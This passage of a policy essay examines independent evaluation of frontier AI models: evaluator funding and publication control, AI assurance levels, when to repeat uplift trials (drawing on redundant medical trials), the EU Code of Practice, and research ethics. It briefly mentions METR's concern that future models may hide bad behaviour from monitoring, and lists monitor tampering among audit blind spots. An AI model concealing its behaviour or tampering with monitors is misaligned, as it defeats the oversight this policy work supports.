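An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers usually invite or hire evaluators, and set the terms in both cases. A few laws have begun to require outside audits, but most outside evaluation is still voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's framework to have third parties replicate its evaluations, except perhaps as part of a deeper assessment that OpenAI's safety group can request.

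Money is the most obvious obstacle to independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor's fee must not depend on its findings, but that this is not enough, since an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Rules in other industries treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence. Few AI evaluators could meet that standard, because there are so few large developers to work for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists alternatives, including public or pooled funding and having a regulator keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies.

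Refusing payment only partly removes an evaluator's dependence on the developer. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no money for its evaluations but accepts access to models and free use of them. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer that dislikes a report could still decline to share its next model with METR.

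A funder may also see more of a test than it should. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This made the score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misused the answers.

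Access is more complicated, because evaluators need the developer's help to do their job well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its replies but learn little else about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and have comprehensive information about it. Charnock and colleagues warn that too little access, information or time makes an evaluation less rigorous. An independent evaluator that refuses all help from the developer may miss a dangerous ability that the developer's staff could have found.

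Choosing the method raises the same difficulty. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex coding software for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such advice can improve elicitation, but an evaluator that follows it without question may repeat the developer's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide for themselves what to measure, how to elicit an ability and what counts as success. It is probably best for evaluators to take the developer's advice on elicitation but keep control of the tasks and scoring. They can also run the test with and without the advice, as Glazunov and Brand effectively did with Meta's prompt.

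Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they would be checking or have recently worked there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares and require a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. They concede that strict rules might leave too few qualified people, and suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. These rules would limit conflicts of interest, but people who learned to test models in the same few companies may well overlook the same things even after changing employers.

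### Who can stop publication?

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same approval requirement applied when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

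A power to block can matter even if the developer never uses it. If readers know the developer could have removed a warning, they can't take the absence of one as reassuring. An evaluator may also soften a sentence before anyone asks. METR deserves credit for publishing the terms, since readers can then decide how much to discount the report. The *Open Problems* paper proposes a stronger protection, a legal right for evaluators to publish critical findings.

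In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators employee-like access to their companies. This could solve much of the access problem, and METR has said that some risks can't be assessed without such access. For example, METR worries that future models may learn to hide bad behaviour from the developer's monitoring, which a test before release would not reveal. But Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication already threaten these evaluators' independence. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may also come to share its assumptions.

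Kalkar and colleagues and many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* belong to organisations that carry out or promote independent evaluation. They have an interest in seeing more of it, which may influence how much they say is needed. But their account of the present arrangements agrees with what METR disclosed about its own arrangements.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's unverified claims.

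| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through prompts and replies; some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, test logs and staff; part of the model's workings | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
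| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, system or decision | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues did not consider either of the top two levels achievable when they wrote. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit AAL-1 fairly well. METR had access to two versions of the model and to the model's written reasoning, and it relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire for some other information.

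The levels are useful because "independent" can otherwise mean anything from three weeks of prompting to a permanent inspection team. However, they mainly measure how well an auditor could detect a false or careless claim by the company, and an honest, careful company can still use a bad test. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations. This should reveal whether the developer has reported only its favourable results, but it could miss a weakness in the tests themselves. For example, an auditor who faithfully repeated Meta's buffer overflow test on GPT-4 Turbo would have got about 0.02 and concluded that the model was very bad at the task.

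AAL-2 auditors would also do extensive red-teaming of their own, which might catch such a mistake. But only AAL-4 explicitly calls for verification by multiple teams with no shared dependencies. That requirement would be useful at much lower levels. Two modest evaluations by teams with different methods might catch more errors than one deep audit. At the estimated prices, a developer could buy two AAL-1 audits for about the price of one AAL-2 audit.

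### When rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. The tests mostly examined how the models behaved, including whether they would cooperate with misuse or flatter the user, rather than whether they could help someone make a weapon.

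These tests were independent in several ways that METR's work for OpenAI was not. Each company had its own staff, money and methods, and neither needed the other's business. Rivals also have good reason to look hard for faults. But each company knew that the other was testing its models at the same time, which may have encouraged both to be polite. Both also stood to benefit from showing that developers can check one another without a regulator.

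The exchange produced new evidence about the models, but it did little to verify earlier results, because each company brought its own tests instead of repeating the other's. Glazunov and Brand came closer to verification when they reran Meta's tests and then improved them. They didn't need an agreement with Meta, because Meta had described its method openly and anyone could pay to use GPT-4 Turbo.

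A rival would find it much harder to verify Anthropic's trials of biological attack planning, because Anthropic would have to share its unrestricted model and grading rubric. A government institute or a specialist non-profit would be a safer choice, provided it could publish its conclusion without Anthropic's approval.

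## When is a repeat needless?

Medical researchers have repeated one another's trials for decades, and some have counted how many of those repeats were unnecessary. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and his co-authors published an analysis of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during and after surgery. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, researchers kept running trials long after there was strong evidence that the drug substantially reduced the need for blood transfusions.

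They had apparently read little of that evidence. Between 1987 and 2002, the share of relevant earlier reports that a new report cited fell from a high of 33% to 10%. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median trial. None cited the systematic reviews of 1994 and 1997, which had already brought the results together.

### Finding out when the answer became clear

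Cumulative meta-analysis can show roughly when further trials stopped being useful. The analyst puts the trials in order of date and recalculates the combined result after each one, giving more weight to the more precise trials. In the simplest version, the combined effect after k trials is

d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here dᵢ is the effect found in trial i, and wᵢ is 1 divided by the square of that trial's standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the result. The standard error of the combined effect is 1 / √(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ), so it shrinks with every added trial.

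Four small trials might each find that a drug spares 20 patients in 100 a transfusion, with a standard error of 20 points. Each trial's 95% confidence interval would run from −19 to 59 points, so none would be statistically significant. Combined, the four results would have a standard error of 10 points and an interval from just above zero to just under 40. A fifth team that looked only at the separate results would think it was still unclear whether the drug reduces transfusions.

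By this method, the effect of aprotinin on bleeding was clear after the twelfth trial, in 1992. An editorial in *The Lancet* therefore called many of the later trials unnecessary, as Rosén (2009) recounts in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*.

To avoid needless repeats, Testing Treatments recommends reviewing the existing evidence before designing a new trial. It blames funders, universities, ethics committees and journals, as well as researchers, for allowing unnecessary research. AI evaluators can only partly follow this advice, because some uplift trials are never made public. Before recruiting anyone, evaluators could at least ask developers and government institutes which trials they have run, how large those trials were and what the results were.

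### Heart patients without statins

The largest count of needless trials concerns statins, which lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks. In *Effect of redundant clinical trials from mainland China evaluating statins*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2021) found 2,577 trials that compared statins with a placebo or no treatment in people with coronary artery disease. Chinese medical guidelines had strongly recommended statins for these patients in March and April 2007. Jia and colleagues allowed a year for the news to spread, and counted 2,045 trials as redundant because they began or were still recruiting after that.

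Fewer than a fifth of the redundant trials, 360 in all, gave figures for events such as heart attacks and strokes. Jia and colleagues estimated from these trials that untreated patients had 3,470 more events, including 559 deaths, than they would have had on statins. The estimate is uncertain because they did not check how well each trial had randomised its patients. The real harm may have been greater, since the other redundant trials gave no figures for such events.

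The cut-off was generous, because cumulative meta-analysis had shown a benefit by 2002 for one group of patients and by 2004 for the others. Even if researchers needed five years to absorb the guidelines, 1,478 trials would still have been redundant. Jia and colleagues did not rely on the meta-analysis alone, because early trials tend to exaggerate benefits and later ones sometimes reverse them. In this case, all but four of the 2,577 trials concluded that statins were safe and effective.

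Several safeguards had failed. Only 13% of the redundant trials reported approval from an ethics committee, and none of the 2,577 was in a trial registry. The problem extends beyond statins. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* counts 775 redundant trials among 983 in mainland China that had withheld a routine treatment from heart-attack patients.

These patients suffered because researchers withheld a treatment known to work. People in the internet-only group of an uplift trial are not denied any such treatment. The statin figures are therefore a good reason to check earlier evidence, but they don't measure how much harm a needless AI trial would do.

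### What the aprotinin trials had not asked

A later trial led by Fergusson complicates the aprotinin example. Fergusson, Hébert and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery*, compared aprotinin with two alternative drugs. Within 30 days, 6.0% of the aprotinin patients had died, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% of those given the alternatives. The organisers stopped the trial early, and aprotinin came off the market.

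Most of the dozens of earlier trials were not designed to detect excess deaths. Rosén reviewed the 52 studies included in a 2007 meta-analysis that had found no excess deaths. One was not a randomised trial. Of the other 51, only seven had deaths among their objectives, and none was large enough to detect a difference in deaths. Only 16 gave a follow-up period, which ranged from 24 hours to three months.

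David Henry, who led the 2007 meta-analysis, replied that one purpose of combining small trials is to study events that no single trial could study alone. His data still showed no increase in deaths compared with a placebo or no treatment when the non-randomised study was left out. But he accepted that trials may have failed to report some deaths, which could have hidden an effect. The safety question stayed open for years. *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk* reports that a committee of the European Medicines Agency concluded in 2012 that aprotinin's benefits outweighed its risks for suitably managed patients having only bypass surgery.

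More trials can be needless for one question and badly needed for another. By the late 1990s, another small trial measuring bleeding was a waste, but a large trial measuring deaths could have saved lives. Uplift research may be in a similar position. Several trials have assessed beginners' plans on paper, but apparently no published trial has tested trained people in a laboratory.

### Why reassuring results expire

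Aprotinin was the same drug in 2002 as in 1992, so analysts could average trial results from both years, but AI models change within months. Averaging trials of GPT-4 with trials of a 2026 model would give a precise estimate that didn't apply to either model.

This matters most for reassuring results. In the example from the previous section, one negative result left a 7.7% chance that a model gave people serious uplift, and an independent second negative cut this to 2.7%. Now suppose that each later model has a 10% chance of being the first to give serious uplift, and that the models after it keep the ability. Three models later, the chance that the newest one is dangerous is 33% if evaluators ran only the first test and 29% if they ran both. The second test was useful for a decision about the original model, but it provides very little information about the current one.

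A finding that a model is dangerous usually stays valid longer than a finding that it is safe, because developers rarely release a flagship model that is worse at biology or hacking than the last one. Unless something else has changed, they can assume that the new model also needs safeguards.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical reason for treating the two kinds of result differently. In their model, danger is a single scale, and the evaluator reports the highest level at which any test detects it. Tests can miss a danger but never invent one, so the result is always a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of failing to notice that an AI system has passed a threshold is

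e^(−r(y − y*))

where y* is the threshold, y is the system's true level of danger and r is the sensitivity of the tests. With r equal to 1, evaluators miss a system that is one unit past the threshold 37% of the time, and one that is three units past it only 5% of the time. But if they have no tests for the top two of those three units, they still miss it 37% of the time. Their underestimate also grows as the system improves. Something like this seems to be happening with biology question sets that the best models have nearly mastered.

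There are exceptions. In practice, tests sometimes indicate a danger that doesn't exist, for instance when a model has seen the answers in training or finds a shortcut that the evaluator overlooked. A smaller model may lack its predecessor's abilities, and a developer can filter hazardous biology out of the training data. A model's skill at exploiting a particular software flaw also matters less once most people have installed the fix.

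Rechecking a worrying evaluation result can be worthwhile, especially since strict safeguards block some legitimate scientific questions. The developer can keep the safeguards on during the recheck.

Some reassuring findings last, too. One of Active Site's organisers, writing for METR, values the trial partly because it measured how well beginners do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That baseline doesn't depend on any chatbot, though it will become outdated if ordinary web searches become more helpful. But a reassuring result can stop being valid even when the model stays the same, since other people may need months to build the tools that bring out its full ability.

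### When an earlier model's assessment is enough

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows developers not to repeat any part of a model's earlier assessment that is still appropriate. This rule is in the chapter on safety and security, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted and which applies to the most advanced models. The European Commission presents the Code as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

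The chapter also allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model, called the safe reference model. The comparison covers one type of risk at a time, so a model could meet the standard for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

To serve as the reference, a model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer made it. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The other model then has to meet three conditions:

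- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause this type of harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model. The developer may ignore a negligible difference, or a small gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has increased.

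The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

A developer that meets the conditions does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report otherwise required every six months on its most capable models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. Once the company had shown that Opus, the largest, was safe, it would have little left to do for the two smaller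 models if they had similar safeguards.

This is a sensible way to avoid needless trials, but it depends heavily on the benchmarks. A developer using the easier version of the virology test, on which o1 and o3 tied, could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1. The requirement for up-to-date benchmarks should prevent this mistake, if somebody notices that a benchmark has stopped working. Another weakness is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment.

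In the Code, Samwald and colleagues list the developments that make an old assessment no longer good enough. These include changes to a model's abilities, whether from further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer or other causes. They also include changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses, and advances that show the earlier tests were inadequate. A better way of eliciting a model's abilities could therefore require a new assessment even if the developer hadn't changed the model.

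### Five questions for a proposed repeat

The medical cases and the expiry of reassuring results suggest five questions to ask before anyone repeats a trial:

1. Could the result change a decision?
2. Has the model, the user or the threat changed since the last trial?
3. Would the new trial fix a known flaw in the old one?
4. Could a reanalysis, a harmless proxy task or a question set answer the question instead?
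5. Does the expected gain exceed the added risk?

The answer about decisions can rule out a trial by itself. Suppose that a developer has strict safeguards on a model and will relax them only if the chance of serious uplift is below 5%. The first negative result has left that chance at 7.7%. A second negative result would have different effects depending on who produced it:

| Source of the second negative result | Remaining chance of serious uplift | Below 5%? |
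|---|---|---|
| A team that always copies the first result | 7.7% | No |
| A team that copies it half the time | 5.4% | No |
| An independent team with an equally good test | 2.7% | Yes |
| An independent team with a better test | 0.9% | Yes |

A trial by the team that copies half the time cannot change the decision. A reassuring result would not quite bring the chance below the threshold, and an alarming one would raise it to 37%, but the safeguards are already on. The trial would still produce information, and a journal might well publish it, but it is needless for this decision. It could change the decision if the team copied no more than 42% of the time, or if the threshold were 6%.

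Real evaluators can write down beforehand which results would lead to which actions, even though they can't measure copying to the nearest percentage point. If nobody can name a result that would lead to a different action, the trial probably isn't worth running. Someone other than the developer might act on the result, such as a government writing a rule.

If a decision depends on the result, it helps to ask what would be different in the repeat. A change of user can matter as much as a change of model. The METR post calls for pilot studies of whether AI helps teams of experts to design new weapons. It warns that these will be harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Fixing a flaw is also a good reason to repeat a trial, as long as the flaw could have affected the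 answer. In the aprotinin trials, for example, better measurements of bleeding would not have provided any information about deaths.

Researchers should try cheaper methods, such as analysing existing data, before recruiting new participants. When people disagreed about why Active Site's novices had failed, Rodriguez and colleagues found part of the answer in existing records. Anyone planning a fifth small trial could first combine the data from the previous four.

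The comparison of gain and risk can be put roughly as a formula. A repeat is worth running if

q × G > C + R

where q is the chance that the result changes a decision, G is the average benefit when it does, C is the cost of the trial and R is the harm it can be expected to cause. At the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost, a repeat with a 10% chance of changing a decision would need G to be above $19 million, even if it carried no risk at all. Nobody can put a reliable figure on G or R when the outcome in question is an epidemic. The formula is still useful for trials with almost no chance of changing anything, because then even a large G cannot justify them. It also treats everyone's gains and losses as interchangeable, although participants may bear a risk from which only the developer benefits, a problem that the social value requirement in research ethics partly addresses.

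### A fourth small trial

Suppose a developer already has full safeguards on its model. It has run three planning trials with about ten beginners in each group, and proposes a fourth on a slightly newer version.

A fourth trial would not change the safeguards, because an alarming result would support keeping them and a reassuring one would be too weak to justify removing them. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the model gives serious uplift. If a trial this small would detect the uplift 15% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result lowers the 90% only to 89%. Nothing important about the model, the user or the threat has changed, and the trial has the same main flaw as the other three, which were also too small. It would also have another twenty people practise planning an attack. A question set could check whether the new version is noticeably better,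 and a combined analysis of the earlier trials would cost almost nothing.

This trial is needless unless the developer changes it. A trial with trained biologists might show whether the model has reached a higher threshold that requires further protection. Testing whether beginners can get past the safeguards would also be more useful, because the developer could fix any weaknesses.

### A larger trial of a much stronger model

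Repeating a laboratory trial with a much stronger model is easier to justify. Active Site's result dates from mid-2025, and newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held its participants back. Neither old transcripts nor question sets can show what beginners would do with the better advice. The tasks can be as harmless as Active Site's were, so the added risk should be small.

The trial's size should depend on the decision it will inform. The METR post gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, as in Active Site's trial, detecting a gain of that size would take about 64 people per group, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section. Active Site's groups were already larger, so a bigger trial is necessary only if a smaller gain, such as a doubling of the odds, would also change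 a decision.

A developer should start building safeguards before it has the result. The same post points out that the filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. But a developer that has already switched on every safeguard it has may learn little from the trial that affects its own plans. The trial may then be more useful to governments and less cautious developers, which is one argument for the proposals to run shared trials at regular intervals.

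### A trial before releasing a model's weights

Repeating a trial is most justified just before a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, even if the earlier result was reassuring. If a developer discovers a danger in a closed model after release, it can tighten the safeguards. The METR post accepts gaps of several months between in-depth trials only if a release is reversible in this way and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't recall them or stop anyone from training the model not to refuse harmful requests.

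A reassuring result for an open model therefore has to hold for as long as the files circulate, including after other people have built better tools for it. That calls for a threshold lower than 5%, and perhaps a second, independent team even if the first found nothing. The teams should test versions they have trained further, as an attacker could. An earlier trial of the same model with its safeguards on would not be enough. A developer also probably couldn't use the EU's rule to treat an open model as similarly safe to a closed one with equal scores, because the open model's safeguards are much easier to remove.

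Either of two findings would make the trial unnecessary. The first is that an equally capable open model is already available, so publishing another adds little danger. Question sets may be enough to show that the two are comparable. Samwald and colleagues apply similar reasoning to theft, exempting a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The second is that existing evidence already puts the danger far above any threshold the developer would accept. The developer can then keep the weights private without asking more volunteers to confirm the danger.

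## Which rules for research on people apply?

A repeat study can be worth running and still treat its participants unfairly. The best-known ethical codes require researchers to justify any risk they ask people to take, and some rule out needless repeats almost explicitly, but most of these codes have no legal force of their own. In the United States, the main regulation covers research that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates, so a company that pays for its own trial may not legally need ethical review.

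### Do the codes forbid needless repeats?

American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors of crimes that included deadly experiments on prisoners. Congress created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report (1979) after the press revealed the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The report has three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide. Beneficence means keeping harms low and benefits high. Justice means not placing the burdens of research on one group for the benefit of another.

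Two other codes cover medical and health research. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published its current guidelines in 2016. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, condensed earlier codes into seven requirements: social or scientific value, valid methods, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for participants throughout.

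| Document | Most relevant requirement | Does it forbid a needless repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code, second point | Results "unprocurable by other methods"; an experiment "not random and unnecessary in nature" | Yes, as one kind of unnecessary experiment |
| Belmont Report | Only the risks that the objective requires; a check on whether the research needs human subjects at all | By implication |
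| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 | Thorough knowledge of the literature; a design likely to "avoid research waste" | Yes, if the repeat is wasteful |
| CIOMS guidelines | Studies that build on adequate prior knowledge and are likely to produce valuable information | By implication |
| Emanuel, Wendler and Grady | No value in research with "substantial or total overlap with proven results" | Yes, explicitly |

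Emanuel, Wendler and Grady come closest to an outright ban on repeating research, but only where the earlier results are proven. Three small trials with inconclusive results don't meet that condition, nor does a firm result for one model if the new trial tests its successor. The later statin trials would therefore clearly have breached the codes, but for most repeats of AI trials someone would still have to judge what the new result would add.

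Under the social value requirement, a study may expose people to risk only if it can produce knowledge worth having. A volunteer can rarely tell whether a trial is pointless, because the organisers know more about what earlier trials found, and in this field some of those trials are secret. Many people also volunteer partly because they believe they are helping to answer a question, so organisers who already know the answer are misleading them. Both points count against the objection that adults, who may take a dangerous job making something frivolous, should also be free to join a pointless trial if they understand the risks and the pay is fair.

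Emanuel, Wendler and Grady also require a trial to have enough statistical power to test its hypothesis, a standard that most small uplift trials would fail. After running such a trial at Los Alamos, however, Romero-Severson and colleagues argued that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense, and that researchers should instead record in detail what participants do at each step. This is a good argument for a pilot study, whose purpose is to learn how to run a trial, but it gives little support to a developer that repeats a ten-person trial and offers the result as evidence that its model is safe.

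Secrecy makes it harder to meet the requirement that research on people have value. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady count research as lacking value if its results are unlikely to reach anyone else, and the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to make public their negative and inconclusive results as well as their positive ones. A secret trial can still have some value if it leads the developer to strengthen its safeguards. Publishing the overall result and a basic account of the method would address most of the remaining concern.

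### Which trials does the Common Rule cover?

The Common Rule is a US regulation that about twenty federal departments and agencies have adopted, including the Department of Energy, which owns the Los Alamos laboratory. It covers research on human subjects that these agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. Lawyers usually cite the health department's version, 45 CFR 46.

A company that tests its own model with its own money normally falls outside the rule. It may come under the rule if it accepts a federal grant, or face similar duties if it works with a university that reviews all research on people, whoever pays. State law can also impose requirements. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that formal review may not be compulsory without federal funding, but recommend it because it helps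 to establish that such research is legitimate.

Even if a study has federal funding, the rule applies only if the study is "research", which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A developer could argue that a trial meant only to inform its own release decision is quality control. That argument weakens if the developer publishes the result as evidence about what beginners in general can do with AI.

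The definition also excludes authorised operational activities that support intelligence, defence or other national security missions. A government agency measuring whether a chatbot helps people plan an attack might therefore be able to run the trial without a Common Rule review. Its staff would still have other legal and ethical duties to the participants, but the public might never learn how well they met them.

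A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A beginner in an uplift trial is a subject, since the trial measures what that person achieves. An expert who answers the same questions to provide a comparison score is also a subject. A specialist who only grades the answers is usually not a subject, because the researchers want information about the answers, not the grader. An expert who tries to get harmful text out of a chatbot is usually not a subject either, unless the researchers also study how the expert went about it.

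The person who reads the most hazardous or upsetting material may therefore have the least protection under the rule. A beginner in a planning trial has the right to informed consent and to withdraw, while a grader may have only the rights in their employment contract.

### What can a US ethics board take into account?

Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board (IRB) must check that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects with a sound design that avoids unnecessary risk. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

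Under the same provision, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks. This limit is justified, since a board could otherwise block a study of policing or welfare because its members disliked the policies that the findings might support. Board members are also better placed to judge whether a procedure could hurt a volunteer than to predict how strangers will use a published result.

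For dangerous-capability trials, the limit makes the comparison lopsided. A board can count in a trial's favor the importance of learning that a chatbot helps beginners plan attacks, but it is not supposed to count the possibility that someone will use the same finding to choose a chatbot to help plan one. It assesses risks to subjects in any case, so harm to outsiders is largely a matter for other rules. IRB approval is therefore evidence that a trial treated its participants acceptably, but it is little evidence that the trial was safe for everyone else.

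A board could also approve a needless repeat. Suppose a developer applies to run the fourth small planning trial described earlier, with twenty beginners. The board would consider how upsetting the task might be, how securely the organisers would store the plans, and how important the resulting knowledge would be. If the application did not mention the first three trials, the fourth would look more informative than it was. The rule doesn't require board members to search for earlier trials, and a search would not find the secret ones. Boards could partly solve this problem by asking every applicant to list the previous trials it knows of, including its own unpublished ones, and to explain what the new trial would add.

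Low risk makes approval even easier. If volunteers only grow harmless cells, even a modest gain in knowledge may seem to justify the trial. This is reasonable in terms of the volunteers' safety, but they would still give up their time for a result that nobody needed.

### Rules in the UK and the European Union

No British law requires an ethics committee to approve every study of consenting adults. Specific laws cover trials of medicines, research with human tissue and research on people who cannot consent. Universities, the National Health Service and public funders have policies that require review of much other research. A company that pays healthy adults to answer biology questions may therefore have no legal duty to seek ethical approval, although data protection and workplace safety law still apply.

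The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation covers medicines, and national laws on other research vary. The EU requires ethics checks for research projects it funds. The General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data on people's political opinions, which matters for persuasion trials. The EU's AI Act requires consent for testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, but it defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, so the requirement would not cover most uplift trials.

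### What the biology trials report about ethics

Published accounts of three biology trials differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the protection of participants.

| Trial | Ethics-board approval | Informed consent | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Advarra approved the protocol and all amendments | Written | 153 beginners from the Boston area |
| Los Alamos | The laboratory's own board approved the study before enrolment | Written | Ten employees |
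| Scale AI and SecureBio | Not mentioned in the paper's ethics section | Not mentioned in that section | 57 people; most who did the written tasks were paid, in-person staff |

Active Site gives the fullest account. The grants listed in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* all came from private organisations, so the Common Rule probably did not require review. Active Site sought it anyway from Advarra, a company that reviews research for a fee. A commercial board has some reason to keep its clients happy, but it also offers small organisations a review they could not carry out themselves. Active Site made several changes to its tasks after the trial began, which approval of the original plan alone would not have covered.

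Participants also completed safety training online and in person before starting. A separate biosafety committee was also involved, and the paper's acknowledgements name two of its members. Such committees deal with the safety of organisms and materials, while an ethics board deals with consent, pay and risks to volunteers. A trial could use harmless bacteria and still pressure people into taking part, so approval from one can't replace approval from the other.

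Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers report all harms in each group, including psychological ones, and watch for uneven dropout, which can be a sign of harm. In Active Site's study, 13 of the 77 people with AI and 12 of the 76 without it left early or missed too many sessions. The two groups also reported similar levels of frustration and effort on a standard workload questionnaire. This rough comparison gives no sign that working with a chatbot was harder on people than working without one, but it doesn't show that the laboratory work itself was free of problems.

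The ethics section of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers privacy and confidentiality. The organisers told participants to keep identifying details out of their notes, and participants agreed not to share the questions. The section refers readers elsewhere for the argument that publishing the results was justified. It does not mention an ethics board or a consent form, though a board may have approved the study and participants may have signed forms. Kelly and colleagues recommend that every trial report its ethics approval, which takes one sentence and reveals nothing useful to an attacker.

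### Consent when organisers must withhold details

A volunteer can't give informed consent without knowing what the trial involves, but organisers may have to withhold some details to keep the result valid or to protect the public. The Belmont Report allows incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary for the research, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully and never hide a risk to get someone to agree.

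In a planning trial, organisers could reasonably withhold the grading rubric, and not name the pathogen until people had agreed to take part. But they would have to tell people beforehand that the task was to plan a biological attack, because some would refuse on that ground alone. Volunteers would also need to know what records the trial would create, who would see them and how long they would be kept, because the records are themselves a risk of taking part, even if the task takes only an afternoon.

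The Common Rule has a similar test. Researchers must normally provide the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A review board can let them withhold some of this information if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done otherwise and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. A laboratory exercise with harmless cells might meet these conditions. A two-day exercise in planning mass murder is a harder case, because the board would have to decide that the distress and the compromising records were minimal risks.

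A reasonable person would probably also want to know whether the trial was a repeat. The consent form could say, for example, that three similar trials had found little effect, and explain why the organisers wanted a fourth. If the explanation would embarrass them, they should reconsider the trial. Some volunteers might try less hard if they knew that earlier participants had failed, so the organisers might have to describe previous results only in general terms before the trial and give the details afterwards.

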